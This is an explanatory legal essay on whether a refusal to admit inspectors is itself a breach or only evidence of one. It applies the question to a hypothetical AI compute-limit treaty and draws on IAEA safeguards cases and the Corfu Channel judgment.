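# Is refusing AI inspectors a violation in itself, or only evidence of one?

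## What is the difference between punishing a refusal and drawing a conclusion from it?

Treaties and laws that ban a dangerous activity usually provide for inspections, since a ban on something people can do in secret is of little use if nobody may check. But the party under inspection can refuse, for example by locking the gate, leaving questions unanswered or withholding its records. The law can respond in two basic ways. It can treat the refusal as a violation in its own right and punish it, whether or not the party was breaking the ban. Or it can treat the refusal as evidence and conclude from it, usually together with other evidence, that the party was doing what the ban forbids.

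Both responses predate AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, can find a state in non-compliance for refusing to cooperate without finding that it diverted any material, according to Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022). The classic authority for drawing a conclusion is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania knew of a minefield in its waters. Proposals for international limits on the most powerful AI systems now raise the same choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such limits, divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them, and technical checks such as chip tracking and on-site inspections. The legal meaning of a refusal depends on the rules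 and institutions, not on how good the chip tracking is.

### A data centre in state A

Suppose a treaty bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit in a draft treaty and estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

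Inspectors from the treaty's council, a body of member states that rules on violations, arrive at a commercial data centre in state A. The building holds 1,000 high-end AI chips, and electricity records show that the chips have run near full power for six weeks. Guards turn the inspectors away. State A's government says the company is protecting trade secrets and only uses the chips to run an existing model that answers customers' queries.

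The explanation could be true. A chip of this class, such as Nvidia's H100, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would pass the limit in about 29 days. Six weeks is therefore enough for a banned run. But chips that serve customers also draw power, and inspectors cannot tell the two uses apart from the electricity meter. Scher and colleagues start their chip monitoring from this distinction, and would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips to make it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the task as showing that computing power which could support a large training run is not in fact doing so, and this remains unproved while inspectors are locked out.

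State A has two separate obligations. The first is the prohibition itself, and if the company did carry out a banned training run, that run is the underlying breach. The second is a duty to cooperate with inspectors by admitting them, answering their questions and handing over records. A can break either obligation while keeping the other. It could train the forbidden model and then let inspectors find it, or it could train nothing and still refuse them entry.

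### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. International courts generally place it on whoever relies on a fact, as Green (2009) explains in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*. In the data-centre case, that is the accuser, either the inspectorate or another member state. But legal systems sometimes reverse the burden where the other side can obtain the evidence far more easily, as Bills (2025) notes in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*. A fits that description rather well because it controls the building and its computer logs.

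The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. On the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof*, quotes the English judge Lord Denning as saying that if the probabilities are equal, the party with the burden of proof fails. Under this standard, the council would have to think a banned run more likely than six weeks of busy customer service.

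Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter test that international lawyers borrowed from the United States. Opinio Juris' *The Quest for Standard of Proof Required for Invoking Climate Change Obligations* (2025) places it between the civil and criminal standards, and it is usually taken to mean that the fact must be highly probable. Power records and a refusal to admit inspectors would probably not meet this test, but they might if an engineer also came forward with the training logs.

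Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the criminal standard and requires near certainty. The council would have to rule out every sensible innocent explanation, including trade secrets. Farnelli points out that lawyers generally treat probability here as a legal idea and not a mathematical one, so the three levels don't correspond to set percentages.

It is unclear which standard of proof an AI council would use. According to Carlson, international fact-finding usually uses the balance of probabilities. The International Court of Justice tends to require stronger proof for graver charges. Farnelli finds that it requires near-certainty for genocide, though its practice on the use of force is less consistent. A secret training run seems like a grave charge under a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe. The drafters could avoid this dispute by specifying the standard in the treaty.

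### Five things the council could declare

The same locked gate can lead to five different declarations, depending on how the drafters designed the treaty.

| Design | Facts to prove | Who proves them | What the council declares | Sanction that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate breach | A owed access and withheld it | The accuser | A broke its duty to cooperate | The penalty for refusing |
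| Adverse inference | The banned run, with the refusal as part of the evidence | The accuser | A broke the training ban | The full penalty for banned training |
| Rebuttable presumption | The refusal; then, in reply, the absence of a banned run | The accuser proves the refusal, A the absence | A broke the training ban, unless A disproves it | The full penalty for banned training |
| Deemed breach | The refusal alone | The accuser | A broke the training ban | The full penalty for banned training |
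| Inability to verify | The inspectors could not complete their check | The inspectorate | Nobody can confirm that A kept the ban | Whatever the treaty attaches to doubt, such as referral to a higher body |

If refusing inspectors is a separate breach, the dispute is only about the refusal. A can argue that the inspectors gave too little notice, that the building was on fire, or that it offered them another way to check. Proving that the chips were serving customers would not help A, because it is accused only of refusing. The penalty might be a fine, a suspended vote in the council, or a halt to chip deliveries until the inspectors get in.

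Drawing an adverse inference means counting the refusal as evidence against A, alongside the electricity records and anything else the accuser has. The council may do this but need not. If it does, A faces the measures that the treaty reserves for the underlying breach. These can be severe. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and, if needed, action to disrupt the development itself.

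In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority (ABC News, 2026, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), treats Myanmar's non-cooperation as a question of proof. It discusses the non-cooperation under the heading "Evidential weight", alongside witness testimony and the reports of outside investigators, and separately from the chapters on which obligations Myanmar broke.

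The same case produced a dispute over the difference between an inference and a rebuttable presumption. Myanmar complained that The Gambia wanted certain indicators, such as extreme brutality, to create a presumption of genocidal intent that Myanmar would then have to overturn. A commentary at Just Security, an online law journal, replied that the indicators were only evidence supporting an inference, and that Myanmar carried no legal burden. If the council has heard everything and still cannot decide, A wins under an inference because the accuser has not proved its case, but loses under a presumption in the treaty because A has not disproved the case against it.

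A presumption can also be weaker, requiring A only to produce some real evidence, such as a sample of its logs. The accuser then still has to persuade the council. Carlson describes something like this for nuclear material that a state fails to declare. The starting presumption is that the failure may be part of a diversion strategy, and the state has to satisfy the inspectors that it is not. If drafters write "presumed" without saying which form they mean, whoever hears the first case will have to decide.

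Deeming a refusal to be a breach of the training ban leaves the state no chance to rebut the charge. Suppose A admits inspectors two months later and they find only customer queries in the logs. A is still, in law, a state that broke the ban. Treating refusal as a separate breach could carry an equally heavy penalty without declaring that A broke the ban. This matters because other governments will read such a declaration as a statement that A trained a forbidden model, and may act on it, when the council has established only that A refused inspection.

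A finding that the inspectors were unable to verify compliance is more modest, because it describes only what they know, not what A did. It does not require fault, since a flood or a broken sensor could also leave the check incomplete. A treaty can still attach consequences to such a finding. The IAEA's model agreement, for example, lets the agency's governing board report a state to the UN Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", as quoted by Carlson.

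### What the treaty has to say beforehand

The council can declare a separate breach only if A accepted a duty to cooperate before the inspectors came. Without such a duty, a state has the right to keep foreign officials off its territory, so refusing them is not a violation. The law protects that right firmly. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the Court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines in Albania's waters against its wishes. A general promise to cooperate would not help much. The text has to specify which sites the inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, what they may look at inside, and which excuses for refusal count. Otherwise A can claim that it had no duty to allow what it refused.

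Drawing a conclusion from a refusal requires much less than punishing it. Farnelli observes that the Statute and Rules of the International Court of Justice contain no provision on the standard of proof, and he treats the Court's power to choose one, like its freedom to assess evidence, as inherent in its judicial function. A court with jurisdiction over the training ban could therefore count the locked gate as evidence against A even if the treaty had no provision on inspections.

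The freedom to draw a conclusion from a refusal belongs to bodies entitled to weigh evidence and rule on breaches. An inspectorate with a mandate only to report what it saw does not have that freedom, and a council of diplomats has it only if the treaty grants it. The remaining designs also depend on the treaty's wording. The treaty has to state that a refusal triggers a presumption of breach, or that it counts as the underlying breach, and it has to specify what happens when inspectors report that they could not verify compliance.

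### Easy proof or heavy sanction

If refusal is a separate breach, it is easy to prove, because it only requires showing that inspectors were turned away. But governments that know they may someday want to protect a military site or a company's secrets will hesitate to agree to ruinous penalties for refusing inspectors, so the penalty for refusal may end up far below the penalty for banned training. A state with something to hide could then choose to refuse inspection and accept the lighter penalty.

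The adverse inference can lead to the heavy sanction if the proof is sufficient, but even quite strong indirect evidence can fall short. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, which Farnelli discusses, the United States said that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. The Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the American claim failed. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) reports that the judges in the Myanmar case agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. If the council applied a test that strict to the data centre, the charge of banned training would fail as long as A's story about trade secrets and busy customers remained reasonable.

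## When does the IAEA treat a refusal as non-compliance?

The IAEA doesn't have to prove that a state was working on a bomb before acting against it for shutting out inspectors. North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 are the clearest examples. But no rule makes a refusal automatically count as non-compliance. The Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides each case, and it has been tough on some states and lenient with others for conduct that looks rather similar.

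States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) promise not to acquire them. To prove they are keeping that promise, they accept "safeguards", the IAEA's system of accounts, cameras and inspections. The underlying breach is diversion, which Carlson defines as using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the state declared the material and whether or not anyone moved it.

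### The steps in Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Agency's founding treaty of 1956, sets out the procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to remedy the problem "forthwith" and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

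If the state does not correct the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where all members sit, may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These sanctions could hurt a state that gets its reactor fuel through the Agency, but they would have little effect on a state with its own uranium industry. More serious penalties have to come from the Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member but has no duty to do so. Any of its five permanent members can veto them.

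Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, breaks the procedure into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*: the inspectors' report, its transmission, the finding of non-compliance, the call for a remedy and the report to the Security Council. He points out that the Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time, and that the Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council. The finding matters most because the duties to demand a remedy and to report depend on it. It requires a simple majority of those voting, so abstentions make it easier to pass.

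A state can also dispute the first step, the inspectors' finding of non-compliance. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, Iran argued that the inspectors had never found "non-compliance", so the Board had no basis to act. Goldschmidt replies that the Director General's 2004 report on Libya did not use the word either, even though Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme. That report described a breach of Libya's "obligation to comply", which he considers the same thing. In ordinary English it surely is, but Iran could make its argument only because the Statute never defines "non-compliance".

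### Paragraphs 18, 19 and 76(d)

A state's safeguards agreement sets out its detailed duties and follows a model that the Agency published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153 (IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*). Paragraph 3 of the model requires the state and the Agency to cooperate, and paragraph 9 requires the state to make sure that inspectors can do their work effectively. The state may still object to particular inspectors, and the Agency then proposes others. Only repeated objections that get in the way of inspections go to the Board. The agreements therefore contain a duty to cooperate that a refusal could breach in itself, but they also allow at least one kind of refusal.

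Paragraph 18 lets the Board turn this general duty into a specific demand. If the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no material has gone into weapons, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even if the state has started a legal dispute. Once the Board has named a site or a set of documents, it is also much easier to show that the state refused.

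Paragraph 19 allows the Board to make the reports described in Article XII.C, and take the other measures listed there, if it concludes that inspectors cannot rule out diversion. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. This gives the Board a third option besides treating the refusal as a breach or inferring diversion from it.

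The drafters chose this wording because they doubted that the Agency could ever prove diversion. Carlson writes that inspectors are unlikely to come across a nuclear weapon and more likely to find hints of weapons-related work. For the same reason, the aim of the model agreement is to detect diversion for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson adds that the Board still can't infer that a purpose was forbidden just because it is unknown.

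Paragraph 19 also gives the Board a way to avoid arbitration. Most disputes about a safeguards agreement can go to an arbitral tribunal, but paragraph 22 excludes findings under paragraph 19. On that wording, a state accused of breaking its duty to cooperate could ask arbitrators to review the charge, but a state that the Agency merely could not verify would have no such option.

Paragraph 76(d) covers situations in which a state may have good reason to limit inspectors' access. Carlson's example is a major safety problem, which may justify keeping inspectors away from a site for a limited time. The state and the Agency must then promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the Board. Nobody had invoked the paragraph when Carlson wrote in 2022. He uses it to argue that a state refuses to cooperate when it makes no good-faith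 effort to find an alternative that would satisfy the Agency.

### Does the Board have to report a refusal?

In March 2009 the Agency's legal adviser classified several of Iran's actions, including its refusal to admit inspectors to a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) called the refusal "inconsistent" with Iran's obligations and said that it impeded the Agency's rights, but did not call it non-compliance. On this view the Board has to judge whether such conduct has left the Agency unable to verify the absence of diversion. If it has, the Board can report it but does not have to, and the adviser emphasised the word "may" in paragraph 19. The adviser also said that non-compliance had no defined meaning beyond the ordinary one and "does not function as a trigger for any obligatory action by the Board".

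Carlson disagrees. He takes non-compliance to mean a material breach, which in treaty law is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The whole purpose of a safeguards agreement is verification, so he argues that making verification impossible is enough on its own for a finding of non-compliance. His examples of refusal are blocking a special inspection (one that goes beyond the routine visits and sites) and ignoring a demand under paragraph 18.

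He also reads "may" in paragraph 19 differently, as giving the Board the power to find non-compliance on strong suspicion. In his view, once the Board has done so, the Statute's "shall report" requires it to report. His main evidence is a review of the negotiations compiled by American participants. But the sentence he quotes from it describes paragraph 19 as letting the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". This seems to fit the legal adviser's reading at least as well as his own. If the Board can report under paragraph 19 without finding non-compliance, such a report does not trigger the Statute's duty to report.

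Carlson's argument is stronger once the Board has found non-compliance, since Article XII.C then uses "shall". Goldschmidt's position is between the two. He thinks the Board need not make a finding if the circumstances don't warrant it. If it does make one, it must report it, but can choose when.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took the strict view in September 2026. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report its finding against Iran and had put this off at successive meetings since June 2025. Because a majority of the Board can postpone a report for well over a year, the duty works much like a discretion in practice.

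Goldschmidt wanted to reduce that discretion. Under his main proposal, the Board would treat any special report from the Director General about a particular state as a report of non-compliance unless it expressly stated otherwise. He also proposed that the Security Council pass standing resolutions before the next crisis. One would require a non-compliant state that does not fully cooperate to suspend enrichment and other sensitive nuclear work. Another would require a state that leaves the NPT after a finding of non-compliance to return the materials and equipment it had received under safeguards.

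The Agency's staff might stop writing special reports and bury awkward cases in the annual one. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because officials would not risk having covered up a secret programme. His own evidence leads me to expect somewhat more pressure than he does.

The reports on Iran and Libya described breaches of the "obligation to comply". Those on South Korea and Egypt described serious undeclared work but mentioned only failures to report. Officials can evidently adjust their wording, and they would have more reason to do so if the wording had automatic consequences.

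### How the Board has treated earlier cases

| Case | What the state refused or hid | What the Board decided | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Access to two additional sites and further information | Agency unable to verify; non-compliance | At once |
| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments, which it then disclosed | "Serious concern", but no finding | None |
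| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium and laboratory work | No finding | None |
| Iran, 2005 to 2006 | Many years of concealed nuclear activity | Non-compliance | Just over four months later |
| Syria, 2011 | An undeclared reactor, then follow-up access | Non-compliance over the reactor | At once |
| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | Explanations and access concerning undeclared sites | Non-compliance; Agency unable to verify | Almost 15 months later |

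The North Korean case closely follows paragraphs 18 and 19. The Agency had found inconsistencies in the country's first declaration of its nuclear material and wanted to see two more sites. On 25 February 1993 the Board decided that this access was "essential and urgent". Five weeks later North Korea was still refusing. The Board found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and it reported the country to the Security Council without having to work out how much plutonium North Korea had.

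Syria's case was different because the Board based its finding of non-compliance on evidence of a hidden reactor. According to Goldschmidt, by late 2008 Syria had denied the Agency access to sites and documents connected with Dair Alzour, where inspectors had found uranium particles. It had also levelled ground and removed large containers shortly after the Agency asked to visit. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to give Syria 30 days and then order a special inspection, but the Agency never requested one. In 2011 its staff concluded that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare it. Syria's refusals had mainly delayed the gathering of evidence for this finding.

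South Korea and Egypt are harder to explain. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the Agency. Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of a uranium compound and uranium irradiation experiments that continued until 2003. Carlson attributes the failures partly to poor training and weak regulators. Goldschmidt considers both cases clear non-compliance. He does not think the small quantities excuse them, since Iran had tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas. He suspects that politics strongly influenced how the cases were handled, because South Korea was then in talks about North Korea's weapons and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran.

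Both states cooperated once the Agency started asking questions, and this seems to have helped them a great deal. Iran itself had escaped a finding in November 2003, despite a damning report, after it promised to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The Board did find Libya in non-compliance in 2004, but Libya was giving up its weapons programme, so the Board reported it "for information purposes only". Within months the United States was lifting sanctions. A state that hid something but now helps the inspectors may therefore be treated leniently, while a state that refuses can be found in non-compliance because questions remain unanswered. This is a tendency at most, because there are so few cases and each involved so much diplomacy.

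### Iran from 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the Agency had spent six years asking Iran about uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared as nuclear. Since 2020 the Board had passed five resolutions calling for Iran's cooperation and describing the steps it wanted as essential and urgent. On 12 June 2025 the Board went further and found, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" constituted non-compliance. It found separately that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Nineteen states voted in favour and three against.

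The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate, and did not find that Iran had diverted material to weapons. Iran had done more than refuse access, however. The preamble to the resolution notes the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and it mentions cleaned-up sites and inaccurate explanations. The Agency could not tell whether the undeclared material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept hidden, but the Board did not have to settle that question to find a failure to cooperate.

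Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution.

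Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged facilities for a while, as the Director General told the Board in March 2026 (IAEA 2026). The Agency stopped its work again after the United States and Israel launched another attack on 28 February. By early June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted another resolution titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board recalled the finding of non-compliance, regretted that Iran had not remedied it, and repeated that the Agency could not verify the absence of diversion. It still did not decide when it would report to the Security Council. On 9 September it voted to do so, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

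### Iran's security justification

Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while it is under attack. In February 2026 it told the Agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said that even talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under threats from the US president (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Iran also said it remained committed to full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

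This can't rebut the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct before the attacks. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson said after the September vote that Iran had never been in non-compliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks might explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, but they don't explain its six years of unsatisfactory answers about uranium particles.

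The argument has some force as a defence of the later refusals. The Agency pulled out its own inspectors because of the danger, and the attacks resumed. Giving the Agency information can also be dangerous, because a report on where the surviving uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it. In November, Iran complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality.

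But Iran has withheld much more than access to dangerous places. In the months before the June 2026 report, it supplied no information about any facility except Bushehr, although 13 of its declared facilities were unaffected by the 2025 attacks. In February the Agency had offered to examine a new enrichment plant's design documents at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. The Cairo agreement was much like the arrangement that paragraph 76(d) calls for, and Iran ended it without replacing it. Under Carlson's test of good-faith alternatives, this counts heavily against Iran.

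The four Western powers told the Board in November that no technical reason currently prevented access, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). This answers the claim that the sites are physically inaccessible better than it answers the fear of further strikes. In September the same governments had said that safeguards could not be suspended "under any circumstances" (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). That is reasonable for the agreement as a whole, but paragraph 76(d) lets a state temporarily limit access if it helps to find another way to carry out safeguards.

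Iran's reason for refusing matters less under paragraph 19. A good reason might defeat the charge that Iran broke its duty to cooperate, but it would not defeat a finding that the Agency is unable to verify. That finding does not require fault, and the Agency still would not know where the uranium is even if Iran's argument were entirely true.

### What the finding achieved

The finding did not restore cooperation. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow. Iran announced this before the attacks, so it is fair to count it as a reaction to the Board. But the bombing started a day after the vote, so nobody can know whether Iran would have cooperated after a few months of pressure.

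The worst loss of information came with the attacks. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far short of weapons grade, and the Agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Despite the disputes over old sites, inspectors still had a good picture of the most dangerous material. The attacks interrupted those checks, and Iran's refusals have kept them from resuming. The wording of the Statute and the safeguards agreement did not cause this loss.

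Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. The timing suggests that the finding may have helped to cause the attacks, though Israel might well have attacked anyway. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme. But even when the Board finds only a failure to cooperate, it cannot stop other governments from treating its decision as proof of something worse.

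Some results do come from the legal design. The Board could make a finding without proving diversion, as the drafters of paragraph 19 had hoped, and could wait almost 15 months before reporting it. The report carried no penalty of its own. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new measures in the Security Council. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025, but through a separate mechanism from the 2015 nuclear deal.

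In 2006 the same procedure had led to binding demands from the Security Council and then to several rounds of sanctions. Relations between the Council's permanent members had since changed, though the text of Article XII.C had not. When the Board reported Iran in February 2006, Iran responded that month by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

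## What did the Corfu Channel judgment infer, and what did it decline to infer?

The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council without deciding what the state was hiding, but a court ruling on whether a state broke the law has to settle the facts. The Corfu Channel case is the usual authority for filling gaps in the evidence by inference. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay, not because Albania had shut out investigators, as people sometimes remember. It was Britain that refused the Court's request for evidence, withholding its naval orders, and the Court did not count the refusal against it.

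### The mines off Saranda

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine off the Albanian town of Saranda, and the destroyer Volage struck another while towing her. Britain put the dead at 44. *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the International Court of Justice's own summary, gives 45. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 German-type moored mines in the same channel. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945, so someone had laid the mines since then.

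Britain offered the Court three theories. The first was that Albania had laid the mines, but Britain hardly tried to prove this because Albania had no navy and only a few launches and motor boats. Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two minesweepers at Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The Court sent experts to Sibenik and still found the evidence too weak for a charge of "such exceptional gravity". It concluded that nobody had established who laid the mines.

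The third theory was that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever laid it. This was the one that succeeded.

### What control of territory changes

The Court first said that a state does not necessarily know about every unlawful act on its territory, and that control of the territory by itself "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". Britain still had to prove that Albania knew.

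But territorial control does affect how the other side may prove its case. A state that has suffered harm often can't get direct evidence from inside another state's borders, so the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences Britain relied on still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The judgment also contains a modest duty to explain. If an unlawful act takes place on a state's territory, other states may ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may have to say, up to a point, what it did to find out. In the data-centre example, state A could not just answer that it had no idea what the company was doing with its chips. But the Court did not treat a poor explanation as proof of guilt or say that a state must let foreign officials in to check.

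### The evidence against Albania

The Court relied on two groups of facts. The first concerned Albania's conduct before and after the explosions:

- Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946. It insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its forces fired towards two British cruisers in May and towards a United Nations relief agency's tug and barges in late October.
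- The officer who commanded the coastal defences in the two weeks before the explosions testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel.
- In November Albania sent two telegrams to the United Nations protesting against the British ships. Neither protested against the minefield, although laying it without Albania's consent would have been a much worse violation of its sovereignty.
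- Albania never notified shipping of the mines, even when it certainly knew of them, and it held no inquiry. Greece had appointed a commission of inquiry immediately.

The second group concerned what lookouts on the coast could have seen. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and Court-appointed naval experts estimated that laying the two rows of mines took two to two and a half hours. The experts then went to Saranda, where on a moonless night in January 1949 they sent out a small, low motor ship with its lights off and watched from St George's Monastery, where Albania had a lookout post. They heard the engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away.

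The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. After that the legal argument was easy, because Albania's lawyer had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to warn shipping. Albanian lookouts reported the British squadron at about 13:00, and the first mine exploded at about 14:53. Even if the mines were laid only the night before, the coastal authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships, and they did nothing.

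By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths. The breach was Albania's failure to warn the ships. The Court treated Albania's silence in November only as evidence that it had known about the mines in October.

### Judge Zoričić's objection

Judge Zoričić, who was from Yugoslavia, did not think the Court could learn much from a government's attitude. He wrote that a government's reaction depends on its circumstances, means and experience, and that Albania in 1946 had a new government with no experience of international practice. It might have failed to hold an inquiry because it didn't know anyone expected one.

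He also questioned the visibility evidence. The experts had said that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if three named posts kept a normal lookout in normal weather. But the Court did not know the date of the minelaying, so it could not know the weather. Nobody had proved that the third post, at Denta Point, existed, and in his reading of the experts' report, only that post was certain to have observed the work. Lookouts at the monastery, 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, might have seen ships go by without realising that they were laying mines.

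The argument from inexperience is not a very convincing answer to the telegrams. A government that was new to diplomacy but quick to protest about foreign ships would surely have protested about foreign mines too, if they had surprised it. The telegrams' weakness is their timing. If Albania had learned only after the explosions that an ally had mined its waters, it would have had just as much reason to keep quiet in November, but it could not have warned anyone on 22 October. Albania's later attitude could therefore show that it had something to hide by November, but not that it knew about the mines before the ships arrived. The Court needed the close watch on the channel and the night test to show that, and it was right to give them so much weight.

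### Did Albania refuse an inspection?

Albania came closest to refusing after the explosions, when Britain announced that it would sweep the channel for mines. Albania would not agree to a sweep inside its territorial waters. It later proposed a mixed commission to decide which waters counted as the shipping channel, and said that Britain could sweep there once this was settled. The Court did not list Albania's failure to consent among its reasons for thinking that Albania knew about the mines.

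Albania admitted the Court's own experts, who ran the night test in the presence of Albanian officials. The results helped Britain win, so the case is a poor precedent for punishing a state that refuses inspectors.

Britain swept the channel on 12 and 13 November without Albania's consent, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. It argued that it had to secure the mines before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove them. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. It called the supposed right to intervene "the manifestation of a policy of force", which only the most powerful states could use. It accepted that Albania's inaction after the explosions and its slow replies were extenuating circumstances, but declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

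The declaration was Albania's only remedy on this point, and it had not asked for money. The Court also used the mines recovered in the sweep as evidence of what had hit the ships. Under this judgment, a state that believes another is concealing a banned AI project has no right to send in troops to seize the servers. If it did so anyway, the judgment gives little reason to think that a court would ignore the evidence they found.

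### The orders that Britain withheld

Albania, in turn, said that the October passage was a political mission to intimidate it, and that warships on such a mission had no right of innocent passage, the right to pass through without threatening the coastal state. In a report that Britain had submitted, the commander of Volage wrote that the ships had taken the opportunity to study Albania's defences, and he referred to a document called XCU. The Court asked for XCU, but Britain's representative refused to produce it on grounds of naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about it.

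The Court said it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and had not fired even after two of them hit mines. The Court held, by fourteen votes to two, that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

The judgment's wording can be read narrowly, to mean that a refusal cannot outweigh good evidence of what happened. This reading seems sensible, and it would allow an adverse inference in a case with less evidence. On a broader reading, a state can avoid any inference by pleading military secrecy. The judgment does not go that far, but it also does not explain how a court should test such a plea.

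### What XCU contained

Britain later released the orders, and Carty (2004) reproduced them in full in *The Corfu Channel Case – and the Missing Admiralty Orders*. The XCU order, dated 5 October 1946, states that the purpose of using the channel was "to test the Albanian reactions" to Britain's diplomatic notes. It lists five possible gun positions, identified partly from air photographs, and instructs officers to disguise their preparations as gunnery practice.

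A second order, XCU ONE, set out the plan in case Albania opened fire. The cruisers would bombard the guns while aircraft from the carrier Ocean spotted for them, and the admiral hoped to finish the "retaliatory action" within an hour. The order forbade any action against Albanian forces unless they committed a hostile act first.

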